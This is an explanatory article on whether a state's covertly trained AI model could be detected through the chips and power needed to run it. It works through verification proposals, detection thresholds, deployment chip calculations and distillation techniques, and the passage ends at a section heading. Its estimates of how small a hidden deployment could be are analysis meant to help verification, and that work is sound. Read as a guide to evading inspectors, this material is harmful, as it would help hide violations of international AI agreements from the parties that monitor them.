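# Distillation and inference efficiency: how little hardware a covertly trained AI model would need in use

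## Why running a secret model was expected to reveal it

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit how states build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Verification is the process by which members of an agreement check one another's compliance. The proposals rely on the fact that building such a model takes a great many specialized chips, which are hard to make and bulky to house. A state could still train a covert model, meaning one trained in breach of an agreement, without the other parties knowing.

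A state that secretly trains a model has to run it to get any use from it, and running it also takes chips and electricity. Some writers on verification therefore count on the chance that inspectors who missed the training might notice the model in use. Whether they would depends on how much hardware a useful model needs, and engineers have found many ways to make models smaller and more efficient.

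### Models, tokens and chips

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what it outputs for a given input. Llama 3.1-405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to compute each token. Engineers call these the active parameters, to distinguish them from the model's total parameters.

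Training sets the values of a model's parameters. A cluster of computers runs the model over trillions of tokens of text, compares its prediction of each token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard approximation C = 6ND, where C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by this formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

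Inference is running a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce outputs. The chips compute one token from the text so far, add it to the text, and repeat. Training a model is a single long project, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and the owner can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow.

AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and have fast memory attached. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with a facility drawing about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip. A model's deployment footprint is the chips, power, buildings and staff its owner needs to run it for a given purpose.

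### The argument in five steps

Governments and treaty drafters have concentrated on training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible controls on inference, calls current compute governance "a governance of training". The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four include a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

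Where the forbidden act is a training run, inference matters to inspectors mainly as a clue. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A covert training run may escape notice.
2. The resulting model gives its owner an advantage only when the owner uses it.
3. Using it to strategic effect takes many chips, running for months.
4. Inspectors or foreign intelligence services can see many chips.
5. Exploiting the model therefore gives the other parties a second chance to detect the violation.

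The premise that a developer could train a model in secret has become easier to accept. The companies building the most capable models have preferred to train in very large clusters. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, accepts that nobody can hide a data center of that size. But newer training methods need far less communication between machines, so a developer could divide the work among many small sites. Rahman simulated runs in which every site stayed at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration limit in the literature. The estimated hardware cost was $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

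Those totals overstate the larger runs. After correcting for the inefficiency of scattered hardware and for badly proportioned models, Rahman equates the $3.8 billion run with an ordinary, well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the uncorrected total. The simulator also extrapolates from experiments on much smaller models. At 10²⁴ FLOP, though, the correction is small, and an agreement with a ceiling that low would have to account for training runs that inspectors never see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that even at sites inspectors know about, a state that controls the data center may be able to make training and inference harder to tell apart.

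The premise about use can be written as a simple formula. *Train Once, Deploy Many*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, models an AI system's output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where T is the computation spent on training, I is the computation spent on inference, and c is a constant that Epoch puts at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In this model, a system that is never run produces nothing, however large T is, and doubling I doubles the output because the owner can run twice as many copies.

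Running a secretly trained model gives inspectors a second chance to discover it. The probability that the violator escapes is the probability that inspectors miss the training, multiplied by the probability that they miss the use given that they missed the training. If each phase carries an even chance of discovery and the two are independent, the violator escapes one time in four instead of one time in two. Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, because a state that has hidden a cluster for training can run the finished model on the same machines, in a building that inspectors have already overlooked. The probability that they miss the use may then be close to one. Use helps inspectors to the extent that it exposes something the training did not, such as additional chips, more years of operation, more people who know, or effects in the outside world.

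### Where "many chips" comes from

The idea that a secret model must be run at large scale owes much to how AI companies operate. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a developer usually assembles a vast number of chips to train a model and can then use the same chips to run a vast number of copies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number of copies in the millions. This number matters for governance because it determines how much a new model can change in the world as soon as it is ready. People who expect a secret model to be used this way will therefore expect it to need a large data center.

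Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give a more exact version in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed. It sets out how states could oversee large-scale AI, which it defines as AI development or deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. The chips can be in different places, as long as a single entity controls them.

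Baker and colleagues chose that size to track the computation that near-frontier *development* uses over time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, so 5,000 of them running for 90 days at 40 percent of that rate would complete about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around two fifths of what Llama 3.1-405B took to train. The definition therefore describes a serious training run reasonably well. For deployment, it limits the paper's scope for practical reasons, because a much lower threshold would require inspecting small clusters and even consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues did not base it on how many chips a state would need to gain an advantage from a model it already had.

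They acknowledge that their methods may not cover small-scale deployment of frontier models. They call this a gap with real downsides, since it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous. They also note that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military applications. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) go further in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judging deployment generally harder to regulate than development, in part because even a relatively small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon. This is a direct objection to the premise that strategic use needs many chips, at least for uses where a single success does the damage. It carries less weight for uses that depend on volume, such as running research programs or surveillance across a whole country.

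A definition tied to the frontier also changes as the frontier advances. Baker and colleagues noted that by early 2025 frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, and suggested that states might find it practical to raise the threshold to that level. If states did so, the definition would no longer cover a deployment on 20,000 chips, even though it would be as useful to its owner as before.

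Baker and colleagues also consider whether a covert model's effects could reveal it even if its chips did not. Public information might show economic, scientific or military gains that have no ordinary explanation, but perhaps only after the deployment had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. A violator could delay those signs by keeping the model inside one organization, for instance to speed up its own AI research. Outsiders would also struggle to tell quickly whether an advance came from a forbidden model, a permitted one or ordinary work. Testing a country's public AI products would not help, since a model built for cyber attacks or disinformation need not be among them.

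### Whether many chips are visible

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives two main technological reasons for building verification around computing hardware: compute is necessary, and it is detectable. The brief makes the second point about large-scale development, and extending it to deployment requires assuming that deployments are comparably large.

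Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities nobody is trying to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. This figure is a detection threshold, the smallest deployment that a given inspection method would reliably find. It rests on a single analysis of public data, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively tried to conceal them.

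Under Baker and colleagues' definition, a large-scale deployment uses "thousands" of chips, which could mean 3,000 or 5,000. At one kilowatt each, these would draw 3 to 5 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts at which satellite imagery becomes reliable. A deployment could therefore count as large-scale and still be too small for satellites to identify with confidence. Detection is harder still if the chips are spread across separate sites, which Forethought observes is much easier for inference than for training. Baker and colleagues would count the scattered chips together, but a satellite image shows one building at a time.

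None of this defeats their scheme, which uses satellite images only as a supplement and relies more on chip tracing, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence to find undeclared clusters. Harack and colleagues also don't depend on spotting buildings when they conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-center AI verifiable. However, their methods for overseeing inference apply to hardware already under supervision. They say plainly that these methods prove nothing about activity on other chips, where a covert deployment would run.

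### The smallest deployment and the smallest useful one

Distillation and more efficient inference are relevant to the premise that strategic use takes many chips, because they let the same hardware produce more text, or less hardware produce the same amount. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. The owner can then run the student in the teacher's place on less hardware. Quantization, which stores and computes a model's numbers with fewer bits, also makes inference more efficient, as do better software and chips.

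In Epoch AI's formula, if c is 1 and output is held constant, ten times as much training computation reduces the inference computation needed by a factor of ten. Epoch lists distillation among the techniques that make this tradeoff. This should worry a verifier, because a state that had managed to hide its training could do more of it and so reduce the inference computation that was supposed to expose the model. Epoch expects the tradeoff to hold over a few orders of magnitude at most, and some methods do the reverse, using far more computation at the time of use to get better answers from a given model.

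Baker and colleagues also expect violations to become easier over time as chips improve, factories produce more of them and algorithms grow more efficient. They doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely, and think verification should be used to monitor frontier AI and gain time to develop defenses. If they are right, a covert deployment that inspectors could find in one year might be too small to find a few years later, even if it ran the same model for the same work.

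The smallest workable deployment has just enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to answer in a tolerable time. Epoch notes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, but a single running instance needs only a few dozen. Three dozen H100s would draw about 36 kilowatts, and the detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is nearly 300 times that many chips. Inspectors would have little hope of finding one running copy of a frontier model, even if it had not been distilled.

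The minimum number of chips a state needs to run a secret model depends on what it wants the model to do. One copy running around the clock might be enough to help a handful of specialists, but not for a program that needs the equivalent of ten thousand researchers. The number of chips required is the amount of work the state needs each month divided by the amount one chip can do in a month. Efficiency gains lower that number by letting each chip do more work, while harder tasks raise it because each piece of work takes more computation. Inspectors still have a second chance to detect the model if, after both effects, its use requires enough chips for them to find.

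## How to calculate the chips and power a deployed model needs

The memory that holds the model and the speed its users want each set a minimum number of chips, and the operator needs the larger of the two:

chips for memory = (total parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache) ÷ memory per chip

chips for workload = tokens per second demanded ÷ tokens per second per chip

The KV cache is the working memory a language model keeps for the text it has already processed. The total power needed is the number of chips multiplied by the power each one draws, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

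In a hypothetical example, a teacher model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them for each token. A student model distilled from it has 30 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token.

### Holding one copy in memory

At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, so the teacher's parameters take up 2,000 GB and fill 25 H100 chips of 80 GB each. The student's parameters take up 30 GB and fit on one chip with 50 GB to spare.

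Twenty-five chips would leave the teacher no room for a KV cache or the serving software's buffers. Operators usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is four servers, or 32 chips, which would leave 560 GB free.

The KV cache holds numbers called keys and values, which the model computes for every token and uses to produce later ones. Without the cache, it would recompute them for the whole text at every step. The cache size per token is 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number, where a KV head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer and head size is how many numbers make up each key or value. Llama 3.1-405B has 126 layers, each with 8 KV heads, and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 516,096 bytes per token.

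Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give the same figure for Llama, 328 KB for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, and only 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, their own company's model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek-V3 is nine times the size of Qwen-2.5 but needs about a fifth of the cache because its designers compressed the keys and values, so a student does not necessarily have a smaller cache than its teacher.

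An operator with only one or two users can use fewer AI chips than the memory formula gives by keeping most of the parameters in a server's ordinary memory. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a single consumer graphics chip. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports 22.4 tokens per second from Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, by dividing the work between ordinary processors and graphics chips. With the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the same system generated 21.5 tokens per second for one request and a total of 33.6 for two. These speeds might satisfy a specialist working alone, but serving thousands of users would require thousands of such machines.

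### Reading, writing and idle arithmetic

Reading or producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Attention over the KV cache adds more arithmetic as the text grows.

When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are already there, so the chip can process thousands of them together. It fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it thousands of times. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token, and it spends most of its time moving data. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move that data, therefore usually limits how fast the model writes, while the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads.

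Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for Epoch AI, that an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB of its memory, because it can read at most 3.3 terabytes per second. If parameters fill that memory and every step uses them all, no user can receive more than about 41 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Erdil assumes that real services sustain about 75 percent of the peak bandwidth and 70 percent of the peak arithmetic rate.

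Operators make better use of the chip by batching, which means writing the next token for many requests at once. The chip then reads the parameters a single time for the whole batch. In Erdil's simplest case, a model on one chip with short texts, the time per step is the larger of

p × N ÷ B (reading the parameters) and 2 × N × b ÷ C (arithmetic),

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's FLOP per second and b the number of requests in the batch. The two times are equal when b = p × C ÷ 2B. For 8-bit parameters on an H100, that is about 300 requests. With a smaller batch, arithmetic units stand idle. With a larger one, every user waits longer and the cost per token does not fall.

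Models that use only some of their parameters per token need much larger batches. The teacher uses one parameter in twenty, but different tokens use different ones. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) considers a model whose layers are each divided into 256 blocks, called experts, with 8 active for any token. A batch of 64 requests uses about 87 percent of the experts. The chips therefore have to read nearly all the parameters at each step, but the arithmetic for each token involves only the active ones. For the teacher, reading and arithmetic take equal time at a batch about twenty times larger than for a model that uses all its parameters, or roughly 6,000 requests per copy of the model.

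Memory often runs out before the batch gets that large, because every request needs its own KV cache. The number of requests that fit on the same hardware can vary widely with how the model is divided between chips. Liu calculates that 16 Nvidia H20 chips running a model of DeepSeek's design, with 8,000 tokens per request, could hold about 70 requests at once under one division and about 644 under another. These are theoretical limits that Liu had not yet tested against measurements.

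Small batches leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. In Liu's example, writing for 64 requests takes about 11 FLOP for every byte read from memory, while an H100 can perform about 590 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte. Even at 80 percent of its peak bandwidth, the chip would use only about 1.5 percent of its peak arithmetic. Real services also lose time to communication between chips and to fixed delays at every step. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares times measured on H100s with estimates based on the chips' peak rates. The estimates were off by 57 percent on average for reading and 40 percent for writing, so a manufacturer's peak figure is a poor guide to how many chips a deployment needs.

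### Ten thousand agents

Suppose the owner wants to run 10,000 agents, each an instance of the model working on its own task, and that each agent writes 50 tokens per second without pause. Together they write 500,000 tokens per second. Suppose also that an H100 delivers 2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a tenth of its peak at 8-bit precision.

The teacher needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so running the agents on it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 500 chips. The student needs 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so it takes 150 chips. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server and network, the teacher draws 0.75 megawatts and the student 0.23. The rougher figure of one kilowatt per chip, which Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies, would give 0.5 and 0.15 megawatts.

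Replacing the teacher with the student cuts the memory for one copy 67-fold but the computation per token only 3.3-fold. The teacher doesn't use 95 percent of its parameters for any given token, and distillation mostly removes these unused parameters, which take up memory but require no computation.

The saving is therefore largest for small deployments. At the assumed rate, an H100 can serve 20 agents running the teacher or about 67 running the student. An owner who wants only 60 agents needs one chip for the student but at least 25 for the teacher, because the teacher's parameters must fit in memory however few agents use it. From about 500 agents upward, the workload determines how many chips the teacher needs, and it needs only 3.3 times as many as the student.

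The speed of 50 tokens per second also limits the time per token to 20 milliseconds. At Erdil's realistic bandwidth, an H100 can read about 50 GB in that time, so the 25 full chips would be too slow, and the teacher would need at least 41 even for a single batch. The student's 30 GB take 12 milliseconds to read, which leaves 8 milliseconds to read the KV caches of 67 agents. That is enough for about 4,000 tokens of text each if the student's cache is as compact as DeepSeek-V3's. The figure of 150 chips therefore holds only for short texts, which agents seldom work with.

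### The text that agents read

An agent works in a loop. It writes a few lines, runs a program or opens a file, and sends the whole history back to the model with the result added at the end. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that the total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. One company's coding agents, described in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), sent 15.31 billion tokens to a model that wrote 20.2 million, a ratio of about 760 to one.

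The model has already processed most of that input, and the operator can keep the KV cache for that text instead of recomputing it. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that in the median step the model received about 119,000 tokens from the cache and 875 new ones, and wrote 214, or about four new input tokens for each token written.

Other measurements differ a good deal. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports average ratios between 1.5 and 7.3 to one for different agents. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites production figures for GitHub's Copilot agent of about 5,000 new tokens against 247 written, or 20 to one. The company with the coding agents had a ratio of about 24 to one after it moved to a model on its own servers.

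If the agents read four new tokens for each token they write, and the chips' useful rate is the same for reading and writing, the example needs five times as many chips, or 2,500 for the teacher and 750 for the student. At 20 to one, it needs 21 times as many, or 10,500 and 3,150. The student at 20 to one would need more chips than the teacher at four to one, so how much the agents read can affect the chip count more than the choice of model. An operator who kept no cache and recomputed the full history at every step of TraceLab's median workload would need about 280,000 chips for the teacher.

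The cached text still uses memory and bandwidth. Suppose each agent has 120,000 tokens of history and both models use 70 KB per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Each agent then needs 8.4 GB, and 10,000 agents need 84 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,050 H100s. The chips must also reread an agent's cache for every token the agent writes. At 50 tokens per second and Erdil's realistic bandwidth, this takes about 1,700 chips, whichever model the agents use. A chip can do its arithmetic while it reads from memory, so these 1,700 chips replace the 500 or 150 previously needed for writing. The chips for reading new text are additional.

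| 10,000 agents writing 500,000 tokens per second | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only, short texts | 500 chips, 0.75 MW | 150 chips, 0.23 MW |
| With four newly read tokens per written token | 2,500 chips, 3.8 MW | 750 chips, 1.1 MW |
| With 120,000 tokens of history per agent as well | at least 3,700 chips, 5.6 MW | at least 2,300 chips, 3.5 MW |

In the last row the student saves less than 40 percent of the chips. Pandey and colleagues' calculations show the same pattern in real models. As the prompt grows from about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, attention, the operation that reads the KV cache, rises from 66 to 90 percent of writing time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only from 7 to 17 percent for the 405-billion-parameter version. *The SIMPLE Law* likewise estimates that when the 8-billion-parameter model handles a typical Copilot request, the KV cache accounts for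 more than six times as much energy as reading the new text.

The last row is sensitive to its assumptions. A student model with a smaller cache per token would widen the gap again. Some newer designs read only a selected part of the cache for each token, which in Liu's analysis removes most of the bandwidth needed but does not reduce the storage. The operator can also move agents' caches to cheaper storage while the agents wait for programs to finish.

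### Checking the method against a real service

DeepSeek's published figures for one day of its own service in late February 2025 allow a direct test. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version R1 took in 608 billion tokens in 24 hours and wrote 168 billion. Of the input, 342 billion tokens came from stored KV caches, leaving 266 billion to process. The service occupied 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each server held eight Nvidia H800 chips, so the service used an average of 1,814 chips. The H800 has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the H100, and the same 8-bit peak rate.

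The model has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes 74 billion FLOP. Processing 434 billion tokens in a day requires 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the estimate is about 1,860 chips, within 3 percent of the true number.

Some of this agreement is luck, because the method underestimates the chips needed for writing and overestimates those needed for reading. The overview gives average rates of 73,700 tokens per second for reading, including cached tokens, and 14,800 for writing. Its English text gives these rates for "each H800", but Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives them per server, and only per-server rates fit the day's totals, with about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, or 227 altogether. DeepSeek therefore used about 1,050 chips for writing, where the method predicts 720, and about 760 for reading, where it predicts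 1,140. The useful rate per chip was about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in writing and 3 × 10¹⁴ in reading. At DeepSeek's writing rate, the writing-only example would need 730 and 220 chips instead of 500 and 150.

Other engineers have matched or exceeded these rates under test conditions. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a team ran the DeepSeek model on 96 H100s and generated 22,300 tokens per second per server. That is 2.1 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, almost exactly the assumed rate, though the team used uniform test requests instead of real traffic.

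Speed is a more serious difference. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, less than half the rate each agent gets in the example, and the average text in the cache was only about 5,000 tokens long. Faster service requires smaller batches, so each chip produces fewer tokens. Erdil's model suggests that 54 H100s could give each user of DeepSeek-V3 116 tokens per second, but each chip would produce only about 530 tokens per second, compared with 1,850 for the chips that generated DeepSeek's output.

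Measured results can be much worse. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74.2 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second, and a maximum of 1,376 across all the configurations it covers. These figures count tokens read as well as written, with eight read for each one written. The 74.2 figure corresponds to about a thirty-sixth of the useful rate assumed in the example. The companion page, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, reports 982 tokens per second per chip at the same speed per user, although the H200 is no faster at arithmetic.

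Memory probably explains much of this gap. DeepSeek R1's parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, which is slightly too much for a server with eight H100s but fits easily on eight H200s with 141 GB each. The teacher is three times as large as R1, so 500 H100s may be far too few to run 10,000 copies of it at 50 tokens per second each. The student avoids this problem because it fits on a single chip, so its advantage could be well above 3.3-fold where speed matters. An owner who accepted 20 tokens per second per agent would come closer to the rates DeepSeek achieved.

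A test on newer hardware gives a rough check on the agent totals. *ISER-MoE* (2026) describes 56 of Nvidia's GB300 chips serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 2,626 simultaneous requests replayed from coding agents, with about 95 percent of the KV cache reused. A different arrangement of 40 chips served 388 simultaneous requests. At those ratios, 10,000 simultaneous requests would need about 210 or 1,030 chips. A GB300 has roughly three and a half times the memory of an H100, so those chips would have as much memory as about 750 or 3,600 H100s. The comparison is loose because it counts requests rather than tokens written at a fixed speed, but the higher figure is close to the teacher's total with long histories.

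The rate per chip also depends on the operator's software. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V4 ran poorly on AMD chips when the model came out, and that AMD's engineers had improved its performance more than 100-fold by the 26th day. The useful rate in the example assumes software already tuned for the model and the chip. An operator without such software would need more hardware for the same work.

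## How distillation works and what it costs

The owner in the example has to train the 30-billion-parameter student before it can replace the 2-trillion-parameter teacher, and the teacher has to run during part of that training.

AI companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, distills its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers a faster and cheaper service (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the method at Google for models that recognized images and speech (*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, 2015). Developers of language models now use "distillation" for almost any training in which one model learns from another's output.

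### From a set of tasks to a tested student

The developer begins by choosing tasks that resemble the work the student will do. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba describes this step in detail in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. To begin training its larger models to reason, the team collected problems in mathematics, programming and science. It removed problems whose answers were hard to check and those that an older 72-billion-parameter model could solve without working step by step.

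Next, a teacher model answers the tasks. The Qwen team had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, write several solutions to each problem, then threw out those with a wrong final answer, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, a summary that contradicted the reasoning, or an odd change of language. The team also removed anything suspiciously similar to the problems reserved for testing. Filtering adds to the cost of distillation, because if a developer rejects half the answers, the teacher has to generate twice as many tokens as the student trains on.

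The developer then trains the student on the answers that remain and tests it on tasks that were not in its training data. If the student does badly on some kinds of task, the developer can collect more examples of them and train it again.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

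p(a) = exp(z(a) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z(b) ÷ τ)

Here z(a) is the score of token a, the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At a temperature of 2, they are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, so a higher temperature shifts probability toward the less likely tokens.

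In distillation, the student's target at each position can be the teacher's whole set of probabilities instead of the one token that actually comes next. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

L = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature τ. The loss is lowest when the two sets agree. If the teacher gives 60 percent to "car" and 30 percent to "vehicle", the student learns from one position in the text that either word would do. Ordinary training would need many sentences to convey the same thing.

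Hinton and his co-authors used a high temperature and added a small term that rewarded the student for predicting the true answer. Raising the temperature, τ, shrinks the adjustments from the teacher's probabilities in proportion to 1/τ², so they multiplied those adjustments by τ² to keep the two terms in balance. These refinements seem to matter little for language models. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, and leaving out the true answers gave results statistically similar to the best mixture of the two terms.

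With the teacher fixed, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_T(a) × log(p_T(a) ÷ p_S(a)), which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL divergence, Σ p_S(a) × log(p_S(a) ÷ p_T(a)). *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the choice between the two matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Forward KL pushes the student to cover every option with a high probability under the teacher, even if this gives some probability to poor options in between. Reverse KL penalizes the student for giving probability to options that are unlikely under the teacher, so the student tends to concentrate on one good option and give little probability to the others.

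### Answers, reasoning traces and the student's own attempts

In the simplest variant, the developer trains the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token, as ordinary text, without needing the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the training text can include its reasoning trace, the working it writes out before the final answer. The trace shows the student how to reach the answer, which the answer alone often does not, but it may be many times longer and so takes more compute to generate.

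Training on the teacher's text works less well for longer answers, because in use the student continues from its own text. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it has to continue from a position that its training on the teacher's proofs never covered. Song and Zheng cite a result from older work on imitation that if a learner makes errors at a small rate ε on the teacher's examples, the accumulated error over T steps can grow as fast as ε × T². Doubling the length of an answer could then quadruple the accumulated error. This is a worst case, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens per problem.

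On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on text it writes itself. The student attempts a task, and the teacher computes its own probabilities at each token of the attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, including at the positions that follow a mistake. The teacher does not write anything, so it can process the attempt in parallel, as it does a prompt.

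The Qwen team used both methods for its six smaller models, which have between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. The models first trained on answers from larger models, which gave them basic reasoning skills, and then on their own attempts, with a 32-billion or 235-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says this took a tenth of the GPU hours (hours of work by one chip) that the team's full four-stage training would have needed. For the student with 8 billion parameters, on-policy distillation took about 1,800 GPU hours, which is less than two hours of work for a thousand chips.

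The four-stage method relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) attributes the saving to the student learning more from each attempt, because a teacher gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward is a single number for the whole attempt. The American company Thinking Machines reports the same pattern in *On-Policy Distillation*. It matched Qwen3's results on reasoning tests for a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning.

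By 2026 developers were also using on-policy distillation to build their largest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled more than ten of them into one student. This merged the specialists' skills without making the model smaller. Nvidia used a similar arrangement for its flagship, Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hugging Face.

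DeepSeek's engineers compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. A less demanding method compares them only on the token the student wrote, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. It shows that a token was a bad choice but not which token would have been better. Storing a two-byte score for every token in the vocabulary would take at least 200 KB per token of text, or 200 petabytes for a trillion tokens. The engineers instead saved only the output of the teacher's last layer, a much shorter list of numbers, and recomputed the scores from it during training.

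On-policy distillation is not always reliable. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics a teacher becomes less accurate as the student's text it has to continue gets longer, so a teacher that does well on its own may give poor guidance on a bad attempt. In one method, the student could lower its loss by writing short, repetitive or meaningless answers unless the developer added safeguards.

### Distillation scaling laws

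Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. In simplified notation, it is

L_S = L_T + G × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's error in predicting text it has not seen, L_T is the teacher's, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants the researchers estimated from the data. G is a factor that depends on the teacher's error and on how that error compares with the one the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The formula predicted the measured errors to within about 1 percent.

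According to the formula, a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's own error. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student gets worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to imitate, until the student no longer benefits.

The teacher in the example has 67 times as many parameters as its student, so the capacity gap could be a problem. Both models are larger than any that Busbridge and colleagues tested, which makes it hard to tell how serious the problem would be. Developers often choose a teacher closer to the student's size. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 4 billion, and students with 4 billion and 8 billion learned from a teacher with 30 billion. The owner of a very large teacher might distill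 it into a mid-sized model first, which would take extra compute. Training the student on more tokens also changes which teacher suits it best.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data and computation, a student trained in the ordinary way always catches up. A developer who wanted only one small model would therefore do better to train it directly than to build a teacher first. But a state that has secretly trained a large model already has a teacher and does not need to train another.

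The study measured only how well students predict English web text when they learn from existing documents. Song and Zheng point out that on-policy distillation works differently because the texts change as the student learns. A law about predicting text also doesn't establish which abilities the student keeps, which the next section discusses.

### What an owner can do that an outsider cannot

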